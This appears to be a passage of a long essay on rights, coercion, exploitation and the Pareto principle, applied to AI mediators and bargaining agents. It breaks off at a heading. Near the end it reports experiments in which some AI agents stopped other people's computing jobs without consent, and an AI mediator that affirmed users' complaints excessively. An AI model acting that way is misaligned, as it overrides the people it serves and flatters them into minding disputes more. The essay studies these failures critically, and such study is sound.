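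People who insist that nosy wishes count must also accept some they may not like. Suppose Carol believes that nobody should bargain over private matters and is sorry to see Alice and Bob do it. Chang sees no reason to count Alice's and Bob's wishes about each other but not Carol's wish about their trade. If Carol's wish counts, red and yellow is no longer a Pareto improvement. She has no right to stop it, but the mediator can't honestly say that everybody prefers it.

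### Giving the complaint more weight

Saari and Petron take the opposite approach to Dworkin. They traced Sen's circles to a rule that ignores how strongly people object to each other's choices, so their remedy takes that strength into account. A person may decide a matter only if the choice imposes no strong negative externality, so an objector with a gap in their ranking can block it. They prove that personal rights and the Pareto principle then cannot produce a circle.

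They compare this to noise laws, which the authorities enforce only when somebody minds enough to complain. They also mention restaurants in the 1980s, where people smoked as they liked until non-smokers gained enough power to oppose them. The noise and the smoke both physically reach the person who objects.

Their rule would cover much more than noise and smoke. Alice's choice of blue over red imposes a strong externality on Bob whichever colour he chooses, and his choice of green over yellow always imposes one on her, so neither neighbour's choice of colour would be protected. The Pareto principle would still rank red and yellow above blue and green, but both neighbours would have lost their rights without agreeing to it. The rule would also treat a man kept awake by drums the same as a man who can't bear the sight of a headscarf, if both have the same gap in their rankings.

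Saari and Petron are right that a remedy has to coordinate the two choices, since the outcome can't change unless at least one person doesn't get their way. An agreement also coordinates the choices, and it leaves each person free to refuse. Their explanation of the paradox therefore gives a mediator reason to listen to complaints, but not to let them override a right.

### Four agreements

Two friends each agree to stop smoking if the other does. Each would most like to keep smoking while the other stops, would next prefer that both stop, and would least like to stop alone. These rankings match the neighbours', so both friends are meddlesome by Blau's test. Dworkin would also call their concern for each other external, because it favours a friend over a stranger, but few people would want an assistant to disregard this concern.

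The answer depends on whether the concern follows the other person's own wishes. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* calls people nonpaternalistic if their preferences are in keeping with their own interests and with what others prefer. If both friends have tried to stop smoking and failed, each is supporting something the other already wants, and the deal lets them do it together. If one is content to keep smoking, the other's concern is kind but paternalistic. The contented smoker might still accept the deal for the friend's sake, but an assistant should be slower to assume so.

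Housemates who agree to keep phones out of shared meals have hardly made a nosy deal, because each has a personal preference about the meal, and people looking at their screens in silence spoil dinner for anyone who wants to talk. It would be nosy if one of them wanted the others to leave their phones outside their bedrooms at night because they thought screens were bad for the mind.

This distinction is hard to apply because it depends on people's reasons for their wishes. Chang suggests that Dworkin must have a narrow idea of a person's own goods in mind, perhaps one limited to their sensory or physical experiences. On that reading, Alice's preference for a yellow house next door is personal if green hurts her eyes when she looks out of the kitchen window, and external if she hates Bob. Blau's test gives the same result in both cases. An assistant that filtered wishes by motive would have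 to guess at Alice's, and she would soon learn to say that green hurts her eyes, whether or not it does.

A third agreement concerns a married couple, Leila and Sam. She wears a headscarf for religious reasons, and he eats meat. He would like her to stop wearing the headscarf, she would like him to give up meat, and each would prefer both changes to neither. Couples adjust to each other all the time, and a rule that discounted these wishes would ignore much of what marriage involves. But Leila may think of her headscarf as a duty, and then her preference for both changes doesn't show that she sees it as something to trade. Sen's distinction applies most strongly here, because Leila can be sorry that the headscarf bothers Sam, and even imagine being happier without the quarrel, and still not want that feeling to count.

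Gibbard's original neighbours trade out of spite. The economist John Harsanyi would exclude malice when judging what is best for society, because the hostile part of a personality "has no claim for a hearing". He argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else. Here, however, both victims have agreed to the trade and judge themselves better off, so stopping it would protect neither of them.

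It doesn't follow that anybody should help them. The title of Barry's essay on the paradox refers to a Graham Greene novel in which the rich Doctor Fischer gives his guests expensive presents for putting up with humiliation. The guests come willingly, but a reader can still find the party vile. Chang suggests that Barry's liberalism leaves open whether people should make such contracts. An assistant could likewise carry out the spiteful neighbours' agreement if they brought it one, without suggesting such deals itself. Suggesting one would reward the spite, and might also reward somebody who only pretended to care in order to extract a concession.

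### When a wish becomes an offer

Suppose Sam tells the assistant that he wishes Leila didn't wear a headscarf, without asking for anything. If the assistant then tells Leila that Sam would give up meat if she stopped wearing the headscarf, it turns his wish into a claim on what she wears. Leila now has to give an answer about her clothes that she didn't owe anyone before.

She can refuse and keep her right unchanged, but she will still know that Sam minds, and he will know that she turned him down. Whenever he eats meat in front of her, both may remember that she could have prevented it. If she explains her refusal, she starts defending a choice that the right was meant to spare her from defending. The assistant can't undo this by withdrawing the offer.

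It may also have wronged Sam, who perhaps didn't want his wish to count. Only he can decide that, so an assistant that hears a complaint about somebody's private life should not treat it as permission to negotiate. Asking Sam first would keep his complaints from becoming terms without his consent. It would protect Leila less, because she would still receive the offer if he said yes.

The harm is much smaller when the subject is already shared. If housemates want phones kept off the dinner table, the wish is about a meal they eat together, and a housemate who hears it can argue about it as an equal. One of the friends can avoid making a claim on the other by quitting smoking and mentioning the quit date, which leaves the other free to join in. Similarly, Sam could give up meat because Leila would like it, without bringing up the headscarf.

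## Coercion, exploitation and rights that consent cannot sell

If Leila turns down Sam's offer, she keeps the right she started with, even if the conversation was unpleasant. But someone who turns down a threat may end up worse off than if nobody had approached them. A mediator that looks for any deal both sides prefer to refusal will find many that rest on threats, because most people would rather give in than suffer the threatened harm.

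### Threats, offers and baselines

In both a threat and an offer, one person proposes to do something if, and only if, the other does something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* notes that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell a threat from an offer, we have to compare what happens after a refusal with a baseline. People who keep their money don't normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat. A patient who refuses the drug is only as ill as before, so the company is making an offer.

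Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article started the modern debate, described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". This can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen, as his own example shows. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, since a slave who refuses only gets the usual beating. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because nobody should beat the slave at all. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

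The philosopher Michael Gorr would let the recipient's preferences set the baseline in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts that if Jones disapproved of Smith's television watching, Smith would be coercing Jones by offering to change the habit for a fee. By that standard, Alice would be coercing Bob if she had a right to drum and asked him for money to stop. This standard is too broad, because Bob's dislike of the drumming doesn't entitle him to quiet for free.

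Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject, defines a threat as a proposal that would leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be if they refused it. This usually means that the person making the proposal would violate the recipient's rights. The threat coerces the recipient only if they also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

Basu gives an example in which the expected baseline clearly fails. Suppose he takes an evening walk in a dangerous neighbourhood. He has an even chance of coming home with all his belongings, worth 100 to him, or with nothing, so on average he can expect 50. A mugger takes only his watch, worth 40, leaving him with 60. That is 10 more than he expected, but he did not give up the watch voluntarily, because he was entitled to the full 100 however risky the street was.

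### Carl's orange wall

Carl's garden wall faces Alice's kitchen. He doesn't care what colour it is, but he knows she hates orange, and he says he will paint it orange unless she pays him. The paint would cost him £5, and an orange wall would be as bad for her as losing £20. An assistant that serves them both suggests that she pay him £10.

| | Alice | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Carl makes no threat | £0 | £0 |
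| Carl paints the wall | −£20 | −£5 |
| Alice pays Carl £10 | −£10 | £10 |

Compared with the orange wall, the deal makes Alice £10 better off and Carl £15 better off, so it looks like a Pareto improvement worth £25. Compared with no threat, the deal creates no value and only moves £10 from Alice to Carl. A mediator that used the orange wall as its baseline would recommend the deal, and Alice might be grateful for the help if she believed Carl.

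Dividing the gain fairly doesn't solve this. A well-known method from the mathematician John Nash picks the terms that maximize the product of the two sides' gains. If Alice pays P, she gains 20 − P compared with the orange wall, and Carl gains P + 5. The product is largest when P is £7.50, which gives them £12.50 each. If Carl found a colour that Alice hated twice as much, she would pay £17.50. In general, she pays half the difference between her loss and his cost, so Carl does best by looking for whatever would hurt her most and cost him least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) points out that solutions like Nash's take the situation before the bargain as given, however it came about.

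Carl's threat isn't very convincing. If Alice refuses to pay, painting the wall would cost him £5 and gain him nothing, so he would do better not to paint it. The assistant makes the threat more believable if it treats the orange wall as what will happen without a deal. Carl might still carry out the threat so that other neighbours he hopes to charge take him seriously. He might also instruct his own software agent to order the paint automatically if Alice refuses.

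It is harder to say what Carl has done wrong, since the wall is his. If he may paint it any colour he likes, an orange wall violates none of Alice's rights, and Wertheimer's usual test doesn't count the proposal as a threat. Kiener reports in *Coercion* that some philosophers extend such tests to cover blackmail. A person is free to report someone's crime to the police, but not to use the report to make the criminal take part in a medical trial. Similarly, Carl may be free to have an orange wall but not to use it to get money out of Alice.

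A mediator can ask what Carl would do if Alice had no way of paying him. He would leave the wall alone, so his proposal is a threat. Bob loves green and would paint his house that color even if nobody could pay him not to, so his proposal to give it up for something in return is a real offer. The question also deals with an objection from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which appears in a course handout, *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than they expected to be, but is only making them a poorer offer. If customers had no way of paying, they would get no goods at all, so the new price isn't a threat.

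The question leads to the wrong answer in the slave's case, because the owner would continue the beatings even if the slave had nothing to give. So a mediator must also ask whether the recipient is entitled to be free of the harm anyway. Both questions are hard to answer, because Carl may claim he always wanted an orange wall, and people disagree about what they owe their neighbours.

If Alice pays, her consent may still be valid. She could reasonably have refused, and Kiener notes that a threat to break someone's window may not be serious enough to invalidate their agreement to a contract. But a mediator shouldn't recommend every deal that a court might uphold. It could help Alice more by pointing out that Carl has little reason to buy the paint. She can still choose to pay if she would rather do that than worry about it.

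People can also make threats through somebody else. Basu describes a landlord, a labourer and a merchant. Suppose trading with the merchant is worth 10 a week to the labourer, and the landlord offers him a job so badly paid that taking it would leave him 9 worse off. The landlord adds that he will stop dealing with the merchant if the merchant serves a labourer who has turned the landlord down. If the merchant gives in, the labourer gets 0 by refusing the job and 10 − 9 = 1 by accepting it. He accepts, although he would have had 10 if the landlord had never spoken to him. Nozick held in 1974 that nobody is coerced as long as everyone acts within their rights. The landlord has only announced whom he will trade with, yet Basu thinks we could very reasonably say that he has coerced the labourer. A mediator that dealt only with the landlord and the labourer could easily miss the threat, because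 it would see only a job offer that the labourer was better off accepting.

### Unfair deals that help both sides

Some bargains seem wrong even when nobody has made a threat. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. If the employer also prevents anyone from building boats, Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because without that interference the person could leave and do better. If the employer has done nothing to keep the person there, the job may be a hard bargain that leaves both better off. Many people would still call it exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of someone.

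Suppose a storm cuts off the power and Bob needs a generator to keep his insulin cold. He would pay up to £3,000. Carl has a spare one that he would normally sell for £300, and he asks for £1,500. Carl didn't cause the storm, and Bob is glad to get the generator. Here is an argument that Carl has done nothing worse than if he had stayed at home:

1. Carl has a right to keep his generator and not deal with Bob at all.
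2. Both of them agree to the sale, both gain from it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If Carl may refuse to deal, a deal like this can't be morally worse than no deal.
4. So selling the generator for £1,500 can't be morally worse than keeping it.

Philosophers call the third step the non-worseness claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on exploitation, most people who write about the subject doubt it. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* cites Wertheimer's work for the claim but notes that he rejects it himself.

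One objection to the first step is that Carl may not be free to keep a spare generator in his garage if Bob could die without it. The non-worseness claim would then be true for people who have a right not to deal, but Carl wouldn't be one of them. The argument may show that staying at home is worse than we thought, rather than that charging £1,500 is better.

Another objection is that Carl has more than two options. He could also sell the generator for £300 and be no worse off than if he had kept it. The comparison with no deal leaves out this option. This matters a lot for a mediator, which can usually suggest a range of terms. A mediator can't justify proposing £1,500 by saying that Bob would have been worse off with no deal.

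Courts sometimes take the same view. Basu cites a 1903 case in which the master of a vessel in danger at sea asked a tug for help. The tug's master demanded £1,000, take it or leave it, and the vessel's master accepted. The court later set the agreement aside and awarded £200. If tug masters expect such rulings and £200 is enough to make a rescue worthwhile, vessels still get help at a lower price. A price limit works less well when many sellers compete, because they may already be charging as little as they can, and the limit would only stop them from selling.

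Stopping an exploitative deal can also hurt the person being protected. If nobody may sell Bob a generator for £1,500 and nobody will sell him one for less, he loses his insulin. The philosopher Allen Wood therefore suggests dealing with the vulnerability, for example by giving people in Bob's position the resources they need. An assistant could do something similar by looking for another generator, or a neighbour with a working fridge, before discussing Carl's price.

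It is hard to say what makes Carl's price unfair, because he gets less of the gain than Bob does. The sale is worth £2,700 in all, and at £1,500 Carl gets £1,200 of that and Bob gets £1,500. A mediator that divided the gain equally would raise the price to £1,650. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which a thirsty person pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If they value their life at $1 million, they get 99.9% of the gain, and an equal split would raise the price to about $500,000. Dividing the gain equally makes desperate people pay more because they gain so much from the deal.

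Wertheimer suggested comparing the price with what the goods would fetch in a competitive market where neither side could take special advantage of the other. That would be about £300 for the generator, which seems right. But not all pressure is unfair. Someone who forgot their lunch has little to complain about if they have to pay more for a sandwich than they would like. It would be different if somebody had stolen the lunch. To judge a price, a mediator may therefore need to know how a person came to need something so badly, as well as how much they would pay.

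### Munger's test of bargaining power

The political scientist Michael Munger uses the word "euvoluntary" for exchanges that are truly voluntary. In an essay for AIER, a research institute that favours free markets, he lists six conditions that together guarantee this:

1. The parties accept the convention that people own things.
2. They accept the convention that people may exchange what they own.
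3. Neither comes to regret the exchange.
4. It imposes no costs on others.
5. Nobody coerces either party.
6. Neither has much more bargaining power than the other.

Ownership matters more in this list than it might seem, because we can't tell whether an exchange is voluntary until we know who owned what beforehand. In Liberty Matters' *What Makes an Exchange Voluntary?*, Munger imagines handing his wallet to a man with a gun. The man could be a robber, or he could be a police officer recovering a wallet that Munger stole. Similarly, we couldn't classify Carl's proposal without deciding what he may do with his wall.

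Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, define the last condition more exactly. One person has what they call unconscionable bargaining power over another if the other is in such dire need that failing to agree would be a disaster for them, and the first would do far better than the other without a deal. Carl has this power in the storm, because without a deal Bob would lose his insulin and Carl would still have his generator. If Alice and Bob fail to agree about paint, each still gets a score of 2, so neither has it. Being richer than Bob does not by itself give Alice this power, since the test is about what happens without a deal.

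Their main example is a father whose family is starving. A wealthy woman with kidney failure offers to buy one of his kidneys. Her husband has already volunteered to give her one, so she can walk away from the deal and the father can't. If she had no other donor, she would still be much richer than he is, but she would be desperate too and couldn't use the threat of leaving against him in the same way.

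Guzmán and Munger would let her buy his kidney rather than leave his family to starve, but they would forbid her to use her power over him, except to avoid a loss. She should bargain as if he had a better alternative than he really has. They find the idea in the philosopher John Locke, who said that a captain with a spare anchor should charge a captain who has lost all of his the same price he would charge one whose ship wasn't in distress. By the same reasoning, Carl should bargain as if Bob could buy a generator in town.

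This is useful advice for a mediator, but somebody has to decide how much inequality to allow. Guzmán and Munger deliberately leave that limit open. A strict egalitarian could set it at zero, so almost every exchange would fail the test, while a strict libertarian could set it so high that none would. A company that built the test into an assistant would have to choose one limit for everybody who used it.

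Basu doubts that unequal power justifies refusing to honour a contract. If courts overturned contracts between rich and poor people for that reason, rich people would stop making them, and poor people would find it hard to get loans or jobs. He is right about a rule based on wealth alone. A rule limited to real emergencies would do less damage, especially if courts adjusted the price and upheld the rest of the deal.

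Munger doesn't think failing the test makes an exchange wrong either. He defends sweatshops because they may be the best jobs available to people with very few choices. He also discusses the biblical story of Esau, who came in exhausted from the fields and asked his brother Jacob for some stew. Jacob asked for Esau's birthright in return, and Esau agreed. Munger thinks most people would call this a bad bargain, but he thinks Esau had a right to make it. To stop him, somebody else would have to know better than he did what was good for him and be willing to act on it.

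Munger also notices that the trade was Jacob's idea. Esau had asked to share a meal, as brothers often do, and Jacob turned the request into a sale. Esau's right to make a bad bargain is a reason not to stop him, but it doesn't mean anyone should have suggested the bargain. An assistant that knew Esau was hungry and Jacob wanted the birthright would have done better to ask Jacob to share the stew.

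### Three ways of protecting a right

Some rights are so important that the law won't let people sell them, even on fair terms. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) developed the best-known account of how the law can protect an entitlement. *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) describes that account's three kinds of rule.

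In the drumming example, where quiet was worth £50 a week to Bob and drumming £30 to Alice, a property rule protected Bob's right to quiet, since Alice could drum only at a price he accepted. Under a liability rule, she may drum without asking as long as she pays damages set by a court. If the court sets them at £50, she stays quiet. If it underestimates his loss and sets them at £20, she drums and gains £10, while he loses £30. Under an inalienability rule, Bob can't sell his quiet at all, even in a week when he is away and would gladly take £5.

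Coleman and Kraus point out that it is odd to say a liability rule protects a right. On the classical liberal view, a right gives its holder control over something. A liability rule lets other people take that control away if they pay a price the holder never accepted, so it protects only the holder's level of well-being. A mediator that can't impose an agreement respects the holder's control, but an assistant that ordered Alice's red paint itself would leave her with no more control than a liability rule does.

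Economists can explain some inalienability rules in terms of efficiency. Coleman and Kraus report the argument that a person willing to sell their freedom probably lacks information or isn't thinking clearly, so fully informed and rational people wouldn't make such sales. This is plausible for many such sales, but less so when the seller knows exactly what they are doing and badly needs the money.

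John Stuart Mill generally thought people should be free to make their own agreements, but not to sell themselves into slavery. According to Basu, Mill argued in 1848 that people can't judge their own well-being over very long periods, so the law shouldn't hold them to very long contracts. Basu finds this rather arbitrary. Mill gave a better reason in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, and that someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up all their future freedom.

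### Waiving once, waiving for good and transferring

"Inalienable" can mean several things. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin distinguished rights that people can't give up, rights that they can't transfer and rights that they can't sell. She was most interested in the last group. In many countries, for example, people may donate a kidney but not sell one. Barnett calls a right inalienable if its holder's consent is "insufficient to extinguish the right or to transfer it to another" (quoted in Block 2003, *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*).

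Barnett's definition leaves people free not to use an inalienable right on a particular occasion. Three examples show the difference:

| Right | Not using it this time | Giving it up for good | Handing it to someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing your house's colour | You paint it red this year | You sign a deed that forbids blue | You let your neighbour choose |
| Voting | You stay at home | The law ignores your promise never to vote | The law forbids you to sell your vote |
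| Leaving your job | You stay another year | No court will make you stay for life | Your employer can't buy the decision |

The right to choose the colour of one's house is alienable in all three ways, although Alice and Bob need only the first in the earlier example. The other two rights are inalienable, but their holders can still choose not to use them. Someone who sold himself into slavery, as in Mill's example, would both give up a right permanently and transfer it to someone else.

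A mediator should pay attention to these differences when it suggests terms. Leila might agree to leave off her headscarf for one family photograph, never to wear it again, or to let Sam decide what she wears. These would be very different agreements, even if Sam wanted only the photograph. If she changed her mind after the photograph, she would have gone without her headscarf for one afternoon. Under the other agreements, she would have to break a promise or ask Sam's permission. An assistant that wrote "Leila agrees not to wear a headscarf" without a date could turn an agreement about one photograph into a permanent promise.

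European Union law on working time gives workers some rights they can waive and others they can't. They are entitled to at least four weeks of paid holiday a year, and they can't take money instead unless they are leaving the job. The law also limits the average working week to 48 hours, but it lets member states allow individual workers to agree to work longer. An assistant negotiating a contract could therefore help a worker in some countries waive the limit on hours, but it couldn't help them sell their minimum holiday while they remain in the job.

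### When many people sign

The arguments so far concern the person who sells a right, but Basu's concerns the people who refuse to sell. He accepts the Pareto principle and doesn't claim that any right is sacred. He also assumes that everyone who signs a contract does so freely and that no single contract harms anyone else. He argues that even then, allowing such contracts in general can leave people worse off than banning them.

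One of Basu's examples is a firm that pays excellent wages but openly reserves the right to sexually harass its staff. Another is the "yellow-dog contract", in which workers gave up their right to join a trade union to get a job. American firms commonly used these contracts until the Norris–La Guardia Act of 1932 ended them. Some developing countries have let firms in their export zones ask for much the same thing. Basu also discusses jobs that expose workers to serious health hazards. In each case, a defender of the contract can say that nobody has to take the job.

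Suppose a job is worth 10 to every worker when few of them sign away some right, and 6 when many do. Half the workers don't much mind signing, and with the extra pay they would gain 2 by doing so. The other half would lose 2. No single worker's choice changes whether few or many sign, so whatever the others do, workers in the first half do better to sign and those in the second half do better to refuse.

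| | Workers who don't mind | Workers who mind |
|---|---|---|
| Law bans the contract | 10 | 10 |
| Law allows the contract | 8 | 6 |

The workers who refuse end up with 6, even though they signed nothing. The workers who sign are also worse off, because the extra 2 doesn't make up for the 4 they lose when the contract becomes common. A ban is therefore a Pareto improvement, but only with these numbers. If signing were worth 5 instead of 2, the workers who signed would get 11 and would lose 1 under a ban. A government could still choose the ban to protect the workers who refuse, but the Pareto principle would no longer support it.

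Basu uses two models to show how contracts that are harmless individually can do harm together. In the first, there are infinitely many workers, so one more signature never makes a difference. The second has only three workers but allows for changes too small to notice. Few people can tell coffee with one grain of sugar from coffee with two, or two from three, but anybody can taste the difference between one grain and a few thousand. Similarly, the workers don't notice when one other person signs, but they do notice when two others have.

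This produces a circle much like Sen's. If the first worker signs, that worker is better off and the others notice no difference, so signing is a Pareto improvement. The same is true when the second and third workers sign. But all three then prefer the situation in which nobody had signed. A mediator that approved every Pareto improvement would approve each signing, then approve undoing all three, and then start again. Basu escapes the circle by relying on the consistent preferences that might lie beneath the ones people notice. He admits that this overrules what people think they prefer, which is a serious drawback for an economist who set out to respect their choices.

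The insurer's offer to customers who give up sugar could have the same effect. Basu thinks that if a worker knowingly accepts a dangerous job for higher pay, we should not stop them for their own sake. The reason for a ban would be to protect other workers, especially those who most dislike the risk, who can find only worse jobs once employers expect people to accept it.

Basu's second argument applies when an economy could settle into more than one stable state. If wages are low, poor families send their children to work, and the extra labour keeps wages low. If wages are high, families can manage without their children's earnings. Taking one child out of work makes that family poorer, but taking all the children out may raise adult wages enough to leave the families better off. A limit on working hours might raise hourly pay in the same way, so that people no longer want to work 14 hours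 a day.

These arguments show that a ban can be right, but they don't show that any particular ban is. Basu thinks the first argument justifies a ban on harassment contracts. He says economists still have to work out whether it also applies to contracts that involve dangerous jobs or giving up union rights in export zones. If it doesn't, he thinks the law should let people sign them. A ban on hazardous work could also cause a very poor worker to starve by taking away their job.

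The argument matters more for an AI assistant than for a human mediator. Someone who helps one worker negotiate one contract can reasonably ignore the effect on everybody else's wages. If an assistant serves a million workers and gives the same advice whenever the numbers look the same, its advice works more like a rule. Each worker could do better by following it than by refusing alone, and all of them could still end up worse off than before. *Prude, Prostitute, Pimp and Pareto* (Chapman and Landa, 1985) similarly suggests that middlemen in general can move people to an outcome that everyone likes less, even though every contract along the way was rightful.

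### The libertarian reply

Block rejects all such limits. He argues that people don't really own something unless they may sell it, and he applies this even to selling oneself into slavery. Suppose a poor man's child will die without a treatment that costs $1 million, and a rich man will pay for it if the father becomes his slave. The father wants to accept. But if a law meant to protect the father will help him escape the next day, the rich man won't pay for the only thing the father can sell, and the child will die.

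Murray Rothbard, another libertarian, had argued that people can sell their labour but not their will. A slave who changes his mind still has a will, and if the master then keeps him by force, the slavery is no longer voluntary. Block answers that the contract covers what the master may do to the slave's body, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can transfer a will. In his view, the slave agreed in advance to be whipped and was paid for it. Block admits that few libertarians accept this.

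The sick child is a strong example against the view that inalienable rights never hurt the people who hold them, but a weaker argument for slavery. The father is in dire need and the rich man isn't, so by Guzmán and Munger's test the rich man has unconscionable bargaining power. The rich man could instead lend the money, or accept a promise of several years' work that the father could end by paying damages. Block's rule would let him demand everything the father has, for ever, because the father can't refuse.

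A libertarian can reply to Basu that workers have no right to the wages they would get if everyone else turned down a contract. If Alice is happy to give up her right to join a union, Bob can't complain that her choice makes it harder for him to find a job on his terms, because he was never entitled to her refusal. This is a good reply when people like Alice gain from the contract overall, since a ban would then make them worse off for Bob's benefit.

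It is less convincing when a ban would make everybody better off, including the people who sign. Workers usually agree among themselves not to sign something by forming a union, and a yellow-dog contract makes them promise not to form one. This weakens the reply a libertarian might make, that such an agreement would make a law unnecessary.

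## What AI mediators and bargaining agents do in experiments

The assistant that serves Alice and Bob is imaginary, but researchers have started to test real AI systems that mediate disputes or bargain on people's behalf. None of the experiments below involves trading something as personal as what a person reads, but one comes fairly close because participants can agree to take back something they said in public.

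### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) asked 164 people to play a seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer ordered a jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller has refused and thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over the refund, the buyer's review, the seller's review and apologies.

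An AI model always played the buyer. Some sellers argued with it alone, some had an AI mediator, and some had a human mediator recruited online who had no special training. Both kinds of mediator had the same instructions to let the two sides settle matters themselves if possible and to step in if the talk turned hostile or got stuck. Mediators could speak after every message. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

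Each seller first divided 100 points among the four issues to show what mattered most. The buyer always gave 57 points to the refund, 16 to the removal of the seller's review, 14 to keeping its own review up and 13 to an apology. Suppose a seller gives 60 points to the removal of the buyer's review, 20 to avoiding a refund and 10 to each of the other issues. If nothing changes, the buyer has 14 points and the seller has 30. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer takes the review down, the buyer has 57 and the seller has 70. The mediator could see both sides' points, so it could find a trade like this without asking either side.

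The AI mediator suggested a trade-off in 38% of its chances to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. Its suggestions were also more specific. In one, the buyer would post a short apology, and the seller would take down the review the same day and give 20% store credit. One human mediator told the parties only that both would have to compromise.

Fewer people walked away when they had the AI mediator, but not by much:

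| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in a walk-away | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

These differences are not statistically significant (p = .53). If the mediator had no effect, about half of such experiments would still show differences at least this large.

Hale and Gratch also added up the two sides' points. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the better the AI mediator did compared with the human ones, but the result was marginal (p = .056, against the usual threshold of .05). It was clearer for the seller's points alone (p = .04) and weaker for the buyer's (p = .16). The comparison left out disputes with no mediator, so it can't show that either kind of mediator created more value than having none.

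The effect on people's emotions was stronger. Sellers' negative emotion, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them, but didn't fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. However, an AI model did the scoring, and its scores agreed moderately with people's own ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear.

### What the jersey study cannot show

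Hale and Gratch counted a walk-away as zero points for both sides, which may make settlements look better than they are. If a real buyer and seller part without a deal, the seller keeps the money and both reviews stay up. By the average seller's priorities, that is worth about 55 points, 39 for avoiding the refund and 16 for keeping the review. Giving a full refund in return for removing both reviews would earn the same seller only 30. Under the study's scoring, this deal would be a 30-point gain for the seller, when it may be a 25-point loss. Ending the quarrel might be worth that much to some people, but the points don't measure it.

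Posting a review is a small exercise of free speech, so agreeing to take one down is a small waiver. The waiver probably does no harm if the review was unfair, but if it was accurate, other customers who have no part in the deal lose a warning. The sellers in the study were playing a role, with a bonus of at most $3 at stake, so we can't infer from their choices whether people would take back something they really wanted to say, or how they would feel about it a month later.

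Hale and Gratch acknowledge two further limits, that the buyer was an AI and that the human mediators were untrained. People may behave differently towards a human opponent, and a professional mediator might have matched the AI. The sellers' priorities also changed, and those they stated after the dispute correlated only moderately (.58) with those they had first stated. A mediator that relied on the first set could have traded away something that had come to matter more to the seller.

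In a real dispute, a mediator has to find out what people want. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, compared an AI system with professional mediators at this task. They had 38 students prepare for a talk with two fictional roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Each student spoke privately with either the AI system or a professional for 8 to 10 minutes. The AI system's estimates of what the students wanted had 36% less error than the professionals'. The students' trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups.

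But 36.6% of the AI system's messages affirmed what the student said, compared with 18.9% of the professionals'. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a professional rated them less important. The groups were small, and the study doesn't show that the affirmation caused the difference. Still, a mediator that agrees with Bob about the drums every night could make him mind them more, and then offer to bargain over a complaint it helped create. Bergen and Kraus cut affirmations to 16.8% of messages by rewriting the instructions, so this fault seems fairly easy to fix.

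People may also not want what a mediator finds for them. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three with AI help. They preferred an AI adviser (44%) to an AI delegate that acted for them (19%), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they could use the delegate. The AI's proposals were good in both cases, but people with an adviser often changed or ignored them. Ignoring a good proposal in a trading game wastes possible gains, but if Alice ignores a suggestion that she live in a red house, she may know something about herself that the assistant doesn't.

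### One agent for everybody, or one each

Alice and Bob share an assistant, but each could have their own and let the two agents talk. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios where people's requests compete for something they share. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

| What people share | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
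|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for software changes | Value of changes made before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

The fourth setting was a group order or booking in which one person had a special request, such as only a side dish. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of separate agents.

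Separate agents failed partly because many did nothing. For one of OpenAI's models, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% as teams with a shared computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16. In the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading the others' messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 teams had got wrong, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded when the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Separate agents did worse than a single agent when nobody had organised them, but in the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success to 95%, above the single agent's.

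The total score can also fail to show what happens to individuals. In the computing setting, agents based on OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models stopped or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so an assistant trained to raise the group's total would learn to override people. This looks much like the conflict in Sen's theorem, although nobody had a protected right to any part of the budget.

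The single agent in these experiments was also not a mediator, because it decided for everyone and nobody could refuse. Its success supports letting one agent see all the requests when people share a calendar or a budget. It is much weaker evidence about Alice's and Bob's houses, where each of them has to agree.

### When one side has the better agent

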